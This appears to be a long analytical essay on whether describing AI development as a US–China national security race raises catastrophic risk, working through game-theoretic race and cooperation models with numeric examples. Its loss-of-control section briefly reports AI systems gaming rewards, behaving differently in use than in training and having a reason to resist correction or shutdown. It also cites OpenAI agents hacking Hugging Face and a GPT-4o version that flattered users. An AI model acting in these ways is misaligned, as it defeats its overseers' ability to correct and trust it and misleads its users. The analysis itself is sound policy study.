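# Whether national security race framing raises catastrophic AI risk

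## What race framing is and how it could raise the risk

Governments and AI companies often describe the development of advanced AI as a race between countries, usually the United States and China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, used this framing in November 2024. The first of the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or outdoes people at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" priority rating for AI supplies, which would oblige manufacturers to fill those orders before others.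 All twelve commissioners voted for the report, and they attached no safety condition to the AGI programme.

American politicians used the same language in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He warned that people could lose control of AI systems or use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. President Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI, wins" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Nine days later Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI and said the country would keep racing for undisputed leadership (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects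 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). Democrats use the frame too. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, warning that a country behind China on AI would fall behind in everything else.

Critics say that national security race framing makes an AI catastrophe more likely. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what those terms mean.

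Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states in which arriving first decides national security. A senator who wants American firms to out-innovate Chinese ones is talking about ordinary competition, while one who says "Whoever wins AI, wins" is treating second place as a disaster. Much official language falls between the two. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and aims for global dominance, but the prize it names is the power to set standards and collect economic and military benefits, which a country could win in part. Specialists do not agree on what a race is either. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no single definition, and its editors cite an article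 that lists five separate races between the United States and China.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control. AI could cause either through misalignment (a system pursues goals its developers did not intend), misuse, or war. A framing that lowers one of these dangers may well raise another.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues unintended goals and people can no longer stop or correct it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain how this could happen in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding results that score well, but the score only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to raise it. Developers also can't tell from a good score why a system behaved as it did, so a system that behaves well in training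 may behave differently in use. A capable system also has a reason to resist correction, whatever its goal, because it can't achieve anything once it is switched off. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Experts still disagree about how likely such failures are to end in catastrophe.

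The security establishment consists of defence ministries, intelligence agencies and the officials and contractors who work with them. It is relevant to the argument because a technology on which national survival depends becomes its responsibility.

### Frame, rivalry and commercial contest

People use "the AI race" to mean a rivalry between states, a contest between companies, or a way of speaking about both. Any of the three can exist without the others.

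The rivalry between the United States and China concerns military power, trade, technology and Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. It would continue even if officials stopped using the word "race".

Commercial competition among companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for customers, investors and staff can weaken safety even without government involvement. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observed in 2025 that outside testers typically got a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better procedures might explain part of the change, but they should also have helped companies catch more known faults before release, and Brundage saw little sign of that. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o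 model that flattered users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did.

Race framing is language that describes AI development as a national security race. Stated carefully, the critics' claim is that this language adds to catastrophic risk, beyond any risk from the rivalry and commercial contest that already exist.

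Governments don't always act in line with their race rhetoric. The Trump administration talks of winning, but it allowed Nvidia to ship its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not raced consistently. The political scientist Sarah Kreps favours faster development but, on the definition above, opposes race framing. She argues that the dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states must guess at each other's abilities, and that faster development in reasonably plain view could therefore make war less likely. But she also wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, and complains that people now cast it as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first.

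A bitter rivalry produces both race talk and haste, so finding the two together does not show that the talk caused the haste. American opposition to AI regulation also had other sources. Axios (2025), reporting on the Commission's AGI proposal, noted that the administration and Congress already meant to take a light-touch approach to the industry. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, lists the race with China alongside the building boom in data centres, a rising stock market and Trump's habit of treating expert warnings as hoaxes. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, did not mention China in the reply to Amodei that Duster quotes. Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down if they were frightened, and suggested that their real fear was being sued. Some of the deregulation that critics blame on race framing would probably have happened without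 it.

Whether the frame is accurate is a separate question from whether it does harm. A false frame does no harm if nobody acts on it, and officials could do harm by talking about a race that is real, just as a true rumour can start a run on a bank. Arbel and Tokson think the frame is inaccurate. A race has a finish line, and they see none in AI because knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. They consider one possible exception, an AI that improves itself so fast that the leader's advantage compounds, but doubt that the returns to self-improvement would stay high enough for long.

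### From words to catastrophe

Race framing raises the risk only if three things all happen. First, people who hear it must change their beliefs about the rival (how close it is, how determined, how unwilling to cooperate) or about the prize (how large, how permanent). Second, those beliefs must change what governments decide about regulation, funding, export controls and military use, or what laboratories decide about how long to test a model and how much computing power to use to make it safe. Third, the changed decisions must make catastrophe more likely.

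A statement by Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, supports part of this chain. Hegseth ordered the military to build AI into a variety of its systems, arguing that speed wins and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He expressed a belief about the prize for moving fast, made a decision that fits it, and openly accepted the risk to safety. The statement doesn't show whether race framing gave him that belief or only gave him words for a decision he favoured anyway. Arbel and Tokson allow for both possibilities when they write that an arms race can put laboratories under real pressure or give them a convenient alibi. An alibi is a weaker cause than a conviction, but it still makes cutting corners easier. The order also doesn't establish by itself how much the risk of catastrophe rises, because that depends on where the military uses AI.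 An unreliable assistant adds far more risk when it chooses targets than when it manages spare-parts inventories.

The step from belief to decision has better theoretical support. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that expects its rival to gain the power to disarm it may attack first, even if that expectation is wrong. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who cannot bear to fall behind might accept a ten per cent or greater chance of losing control.

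Critics say race framing raises the risk in three ways. First, developers who believe that coming second would be ruinous cut their safety effort, meaning the money, computing power and time they put into making a system safe instead of going faster. Second, each country sees the other's haste as a threat and speeds up in response, leaving both less safe, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. Third, talk of a race can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who believe they are in a race start racing. Arbel and Tokson argue for all three and say that the loss of safety worries them most.

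Defenders of race framing argue that security establishments take loss of control seriously because an uncontrollable weapon is useless to them. They also argue that government security rules would make AI laboratories more disciplined than the market alone does. Finally, they say a country whose AI is more capable than its nearest competitor's could use some of that lead to work on safety, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024.

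The critics and the defenders could all be partly right, because a laboratory can improve its security and still rush its testing.

### The choice of comparison

To say that race framing raises the risk is to compare it with something. In symbols, the added effect is

P(catastrophe | race frame) − P(catastrophe | alternative frame).

Comparing the risk with and without race framing requires starting both cases with the same rivalry between countries and the same commercial competition. These must then be free to develop differently in each case. Holding them fixed throughout would rule out, by assumption, the possibility that race framing creates or intensifies the race it describes.

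Race framing has at least three realistic alternatives. One is a shared-danger frame, in which an uncontrolled AI threatens Americans and Chinese alike. Amodei's call for international cooperation fits this frame, as does the plea of Rendall and colleagues for joint work on safety. Another is an ordinary product-safety frame, which Arbel and Tokson prefer. They think a lead in AI is worth having, as in any industry, and that regulators should weigh AI's benefits against its costs as they do for medicines, cars and toxic chemicals. The third is that governments take no interest while companies race anyway. In that case, the corner-cutting that Brundage describes would continue, as would the poor security. Brundage cites RAND experts who judged that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers.

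A small example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a laboratory has finished a powerful model and only two things can go catastrophically wrong. Testing may miss a dangerous flaw, or thieves may steal the model and misuse it. Under the race frame, testing is hasty, but the state guards the laboratory. With no government interest, commercial pressure keeps testing fairly hasty, and security is poor. Product-safety rules lengthen testing but do little to stop foreign spies. The shared-danger frame leads to the longest testing and moderate security.

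| Frame | Catastrophe from a flaw | Catastrophe from theft | Total | Effect of choosing the race frame instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4% | 1% | 5% | – |
| Shared danger | 1% | 2% | 3% | adds 2 points |
| Product safety | 2% | 3% | 5% | no change |
| No government interest | 3% | 3% | 6% | removes 1 point |

The race frame's figure is 5% throughout, but whether the frame is harmful, neutral or protective depends on which row it is compared with. Adding the two columns slightly overstates the totals, because both disasters could happen. A critic who has the second row in mind and a defender who has the fourth could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the race frame is harmful.

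The right row depends on who is choosing. An official drafting a national strategy already has the government's attention and can choose between describing a race and describing a common danger. A researcher deciding whether to bring AI to defence officials' attention at all may face the last row. Both should also ask whether politicians would keep the frame they prefer. Amodei's warning of a shared danger drew a reply in race terms within a day. If a shared-danger message takes hold only half the time, and politicians fall back on the race frame the other half, the expected risk in the example is 4%, and the advantage over talking about a race from the start shrinks from two percentage points to one.

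## Calculating how rivalry changes the risk in a simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical version of the argument that racers cut corners on safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. Nobody can measure the model's inputs, so the percentages it produces are not forecasts. They do show whether the risk rises or falls when racers mind losing more, and under what conditions the change is large.

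### The game

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a number that represents its talent, money and other resources. This number is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

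Each team values its own successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0 no matter who causes it, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity, e, is also the greatest risk of disaster that a team would run to stop a rival from winning safely. A team that wins with safety s can expect a payoff of s, which is more than it would get from a rival's safe win as long as the risk, 1 − s, is smaller than e. The officials in the warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who might accept a ten per cent or greater chance of losing control, would have an enmity of at least 0.1.

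The number μ measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, but abilities can differ by up to ten points, so this rarely changes the winner. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in ability.

### Solving it

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

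Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The authors thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each win it takes from a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so it gains εes/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly less safe, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

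es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne), capped at 1.

Under the 2013 report's formula, with μ = 1 and two teams, an enmity of 0.5 gives complete safety (s = 1). An enmity of 1 gives s = 1/2 and a 50% risk of disaster. Adding a third team with the same enmity lowers s to 1/3 and raises the risk to 67%.

Now let each team know its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win and can afford more care, so safety depends on c. The team wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (c/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Trimming safety by ε carries it past rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) stronger, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. That raises its chance of winning by a proportion ε(n − 1)/(c(1 − s′)). Each extra win is again worth es, and the cost, in the same proportional terms, is ε. Setting them equal gives es(n − 1) = c(1 − s′), and the solution is a straight line:

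s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1), capped at 1.

This also agrees with the report. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, it gives s = c/2. The stronger of two randomly drawn capabilities averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 67%. Learning their own capabilities makes these two teams more dangerous, because a team that finds it is weak is unlikely to win unless it takes risks.

If everybody knows everything, the leader has to watch the runner-up, which is behind by a margin Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It will hold back as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, which means as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without inviting an attack on its position:

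s = Δ/e, capped at 1.

A leader with a margin of 0.2 can be completely safe if enmity is 0.2, but runs an 80% risk if enmity is 1. The formula can be used to compare the effect of a change in enmity with that of a change in the lead. With μ = 1 and e = 1, averaging the formula over all the margins that two teams might have again gives a risk of 67%.

The table gives the average risk of disaster for μ = 1.

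| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

Higher enmity raises the risk in every column, but the size of the increase depends on what the teams know. Doubling enmity between two teams adds 50 percentage points when neither knows either team's strength, 25 when both know both strengths, and 11 when each knows only its own. In the first case, both teams take every precaution at any enmity up to 0.5, so rhetoric that raised enmity from 0.2 to 0.4 would not increase the risk.

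Armstrong and colleagues drew the surprising conclusion that information raises the risk. This holds throughout their model when compared with complete ignorance, but learning about rivals does not always raise the risk further. In the table, when two teams learn each other's capabilities, the risk falls if their enmity is 0.5 and does not change if it is 1. Public knowledge does more harm than private knowledge when enmity is high and capability counts for more. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 42% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities and 33% when each knows only its own. Public knowledge is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability, whereas private knowledge is dangerous only when every team is weak.

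The result holds in even fewer cases when luck helps decide the winner. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a higher score improve a state's odds without guaranteeing victory, and called the strength of this link decisiveness. In the case they plot, which has an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is the more dangerous kind only when decisiveness exceeds about 6. At that level, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. When decisiveness is lower, public knowledge reduces the risk on balance because some states learn that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

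### What a race frame could change

Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of winning at 1 and the value of disaster at 0, which hides where enmity comes from. Let W be the value a racer puts on winning, L the value it puts on a rival's safe win, and D the value it puts on a disaster. Rescaling these so that W becomes 1 and D becomes 0 gives

e = (W − L)/(W − D).

A government that values winning at 100, a rival's win at 50 and a disaster at 0 has an enmity of 0.5. If its advisers persuade it that coming second means subjugation, the value of a rival's win falls to 0 and enmity rises to 1. If they instead persuade it that the winner's prize is twice as large, the value of winning rises to 200 and enmity to 0.75. A shared-danger frame lowers the value of disaster. If that value falls to −100 and the other two keep their original values, enmity falls to 0.25. When two such governments race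 in ignorance with μ = 1, the risk is zero at the original values. It rises to 50% if both come to equate second place with subjugation and to 33% if both double the value of winning, and it stays at zero if both adopt the shared-danger frame.

Race rhetoric affects both W and L. President Trump was describing a large prize when he said that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Pew Research Center, 2026). The investor Marc Andreessen was describing a terrible defeat when he called Chinese domination "the single greatest risk of AI" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). If Andreessen meant that a Chinese victory would be worse than any accident, his enmity is above 1. But "risk" combines how bad an outcome is with how likely it is, so someone who thought loss of control very unlikely could use the same words with a much lower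 enmity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues trace enmity to two sources. One is existing hostility. They presume that the United States would not have taken the same risks to build the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. The other is the size of the advantage at stake. Even bitter enemies are unlikely to cut many corners on the next fighter jet, because it would give the winner only a small advantage. A race frame that calls China an adversary and AI decisive adds to both the hostility and the perceived advantage.

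Some of the audience resists the race framing. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. This is a rough sign that most of them don't equate a Chinese lead with a disaster, although a lead is well short of a final victory. But voters don't choose s, so a speech changes the result of the game only if it changes the enmity of the people who decide how long to test a model.

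Race framing could also change the number of serious entrants. A government that hears that the winner takes everything may start its own programme, which adds a team, or merge its companies into a national project, which removes some. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product, ne. Merging three teams into two therefore lowers the risk as long as enmity rises by less than 50%. Three teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 33% risk. A merger that pushed enmity to 0.7 would lower the risk to 29%, and one that pushed enmity to 1 would raise it to 50%.

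Adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to a little over 1%.

The way people describe a race can change what racers believe about μ and about the danger of a carelessly built system, but it can't change the danger or μ itself, which Armstrong and colleagues think depends largely on the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress can raise the risk, because states that expect a small lead to settle the race will give up more safety for it. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet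 physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States then spent heavily and tested the bomb despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which gave it another reason to hurry.

Race framing might also change what racers know about each other. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to promote secrecy, which would move teams from the last column of the table towards the middle one. That shift makes the race more dangerous at an enmity of 0.5, but safer at high enmity when μ is above 1.

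### Loosening the assumptions

The game has one decisive winner, but if the loser shares in the prize, losing hurts less and the risk falls. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models this for firms that promise to donate part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. Sharing has exactly the same effect as lower enmity. Suppose two firms have an enmity of 1, the winner must give away half, and each firm regards the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity drops to 0.625, and with μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk falls from 50% to 20%. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that less decisive races, where luck matters more, are also usually safer, because cutting safety then does less to raise the chance of winning.

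But assuming a single winner also means assuming that only one AI can go wrong, which understates the risk. Laboratories that lose a race still train and test powerful systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, each side took less care, because it no longer received the full benefit of its caution. If winner and loser contribute equally to safety, their formula raises the risk for two ignorant teams from 50% to 75% at an enmity of 1, and from 0% to 25% at an enmity of 0.5. A future in which AI has no finish line is therefore not automatically safer, because it weakens the motive to rush but may leave more dangerous systems in the world.

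Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety does nothing except slow a team down. In practice, skipping some precautions can set a team back, as when OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Relaxing the assumption can lower the risk, but it doesn't always. Suppose precautions up to s = 0.3 did not slow a team down. Two ignorant teams with an enmity of 1 already choose 0.5, so the risk would not change. It would fall only if teams could go above 0.5 without losing speed. If they could reach 0.7, for example, the risk would be 30%.

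Racers may also respond to a gain in safety by going faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled commercial laboratories that choose how much computing power to put into more capable AI. In the assumed starting scenario, three racing laboratories face a 75% chance of catastrophe. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every laboratory must devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories raised their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still fell to 54%, but the faster race offset part of the benefit.

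In the 2013 game, every team chooses once, simultaneously. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same point gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others. Letting teams choose repeatedly could raise or lower the risk. Racers who can watch each other may be able to make their caution depend on the other side's, which would lower the risk. They may also hold back, as *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms sometimes do to learn from a rival's experiments. But a racer that falls behind may start to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a capable laggard does this when enmity is high, though not when it is moderate. People playing a repeated two-player race behaved similarly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

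The last assumption is that a racer with e = 1 considers disaster no worse than a rival's safe victory. Few people would agree on reflection, since a defeated country, unlike an extinct one, still has a future. Anyone who thinks disaster is worse than defeat has an enmity below 1, which lowers the risk. At an enmity of 0.75, for instance, two ignorant teams with μ = 1 run a risk of 33% instead of 50%. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1, at which teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave them out. The derivation for ignorant teams still works there, and an enmity of 1.5 gives a risk of 67%.

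Fear of catastrophe makes a racer more careful only if it believes its own care changes the odds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race in which players choose when to move but not how safely to build. A catastrophe that hits both equally therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with waiting, so making it larger doesn't deter either player from going first. An official who hopes to calm a race by describing the danger would do well to also describe precautions that work.

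### Adding firms and money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with scarce resources, unlike the 2013 game, in which teams have no budgets. Each firm must divide its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes "doom" less likely. When the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the chance that AGI ends in doom rises. This agrees with the first and last columns of the table above.

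They also find that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. With enough firms, this can happen without any talk of China.

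The effect of extra money depends on the same critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because developers can afford more safety work as well as more speed, but with many firms they make it more dangerous. The contracts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for leading AI companies could therefore raise or lower the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a better case for a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, since it could lead private competitors to slow down. The commission's AGI programme has no safety condition, so it would not obviously be such a project.

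Gan's scenario illustrates how large these effects could be, using a different set-up in which each new laboratory brings its own computing power instead of sharing a fixed pool. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The belief that arriving first matters has an effect of similar size. In the three-laboratory case, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize against a rival by 2.5. If a head start counts for half as much, the risk drops from 75% to 49%. If it counts for twice as much, the risk rises only to 81%, because the laboratories are then already putting as much computing power as they can into capability research. When competitors are already moving nearly as fast as they can, more race talk can speed them up only a little, but a weaker belief in the importance of coming first could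 slow them considerably.

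## Models in which racers can watch, trust and answer each other

In the 2013 game by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others, whereas real racers do respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange and examines why it is so hard for racers to slow down together.

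One-shot models such as the 2013 game may overstate the danger by leaving out this kind of conditional restraint. They may also miss dangers that take time to appear, such as secret cheating on an agreement. And they leave out one way race framing could matter. Once racers can respond to each other, the framing can change what each expects the other to do, as well as how much each minds losing.

### Whether each side would slow down if the other did

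*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls from 0.5 to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added danger of loss of control, misuse or war.

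A country that accelerates alone therefore gains

R = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

and pays c. If R is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If c is larger than R, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But each still prefers to accelerate if the other accelerates, because the rival has already imposed the cost c on both and joining in wins back R.

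A country in the coordination game has to guess what its rival will do. With these payoffs, holding back has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the rival holds back is greater than R/c. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so that R is 12. If the shared cost c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each races even if it is sure the other will hold back. If the cost is 15, each holds back when it is more than 80% sure the other will, and if the cost is 30, when it is more than 40% sure.

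Race framing could start a race here in two ways. If officials come to think second place is worth 20 instead of 40, R rises to 16, and a country facing a cost of 15 accelerates no matter what it expects its rival to do. Or officials may value everything as before but come to think the rival is only 60% likely to hold back, below the 80% they need to hold back themselves. A shared-danger frame works in the opposite direction by raising the cost officials expect.

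*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a coordination problem of this kind, which it calls a trust dilemma. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman say the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war between great powers or loss of control. In the RAND model's terms, a large prize (the gap between A and B) would come with a large cost (c). Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the cost as independent, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Root (2026), another RAND author, also found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

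Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly. AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, and if it doesn't, both countries collect some interim benefit and choose again. Suppose they hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. A country that breaks this truce gains R only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival can answer. But it will bear the cost c whenever AGI arrives. If slow and fast development pay equally well in the meantime, their condition for the truce to hold reduces to

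c > R × (probability that AGI arrives in a single round).

With R at 12 and c at 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when played once, but when repeated, the truce can hold unless AGI is more than 83% likely to arrive in a single round. A round can represent the time a government needs to notice a rival's acceleration and respond, so quick detection can make cooperation possible where the one-shot game rules it out. Officials who believe that AGI is about to arrive have less reason to rely on cooperation. But if faster development earns both countries more money while they wait, a long wait makes the truce harder to keep.

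The RAND model treats the countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put one of them ahead and ask when each would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a state that pauses and still wins causes none. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but by less when technological uncertainty, σ, is high. The authors state their results in terms of how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the winner gains. Both can be combined into a single figure for enmity. Let k be a state's chance of losing if both pause. It pauses in reply to a pause if its enmity is at most

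0.15 / [k(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))],

and it pauses even while its rival races if its enmity is at most

0.15 / [0.85k(exp(0.15/σ) − 1)].

For two equally capable states, k is 0.5, and the formulas give these ranges.

| Best policy for each state | Enmity when σ = 0.1 | Enmity when σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause whatever the rival does | below 0.10 | below 0.32 |
| Pause only if the rival pauses | 0.10 to 0.39 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
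| Race whatever the rival does | above 0.39 | above 0.57 |

If race framing raised enmity from 0.3 to 0.5, a mutual pause would no longer be possible in the low-uncertainty column. In the other column, a pause would still be possible, but each state would need to trust its rival, which wasn't necessary at 0.3.

The result changes when one country has a clear lead. Suppose σ is 0.1, enmity is 0.33, and the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both paused. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Race framing may therefore do more harm in the country that is behind than in the country that is ahead.

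Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear loss of control. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This is better evidence of concern among researchers and voters than among the leaders who would have to agree to a pause, and Trump's response to Amodei in September 2026 suggests that he is not persuaded. The model also favours restraint by assuming that a pause removes all risk and that a state that pauses can still win.

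### Seeing and believing that a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development creates a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet happened. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm, so it ends only when both have stopped. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

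If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, then even without a treaty neither will go past the point where the hazard outweighs the extra profit from moving ahead of a stopped rival. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

Both conditions can fail, because news of a stop may arrive late and a firm may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust as the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational, and they find three zones. Their illustrative case can be scaled so that an unchecked race lasts two years on average before catastrophe. If a firm then takes four years on average to detect that its rival has stopped, the zones are as follows.

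- Below about 9% trust, neither firm ever stops, and catastrophe is certain.
- Between 9% and 17%, the firms may both stop at once or may race until catastrophe. Either outcome is an equilibrium, so what happens depends on what each expects of the other.
- Above 17%, an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust grows. Its probability is at most 24% when trust is 30%, and at most 4% when trust is 50%.

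These thresholds are low because each firm in the example values a lasting truce 8.5 times as highly as an endless race. Firms that gained more from advancing would need more trust.

As detection gets faster, it can first make matters worse and then better, because firms can stop in two ways. If they agree to stop together on a set date, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Faster detection strengthens this temptation, because a firm that waits for proof runs the extra risk for less time. One firm can instead stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection makes this more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner.

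At a trust of 8%, for example, the firms may stop together if detection takes more than about 4.6 years on average. If it takes between 1.1 and 4.6 years, neither stops and catastrophe is certain. Stopping first becomes worth the risk only when the delay falls below 1.1 years, and even with instant detection the upper limit on the probability of an endless race is still 30%. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end an informal understanding between rivals who barely trust each other, although the same improvement would only help at a trust of 50%.

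Race framing bears directly on trust. Officials who accept that China will never slow down, whatever the United States does, believe they face the crazy type. If they are right, stopping alone would be a mistake, because the hazard would continue while the United States fell behind. But if they are wrong, and Chinese officials believe the same of the United States, the two governments will race until catastrophe even though both were willing to stop.

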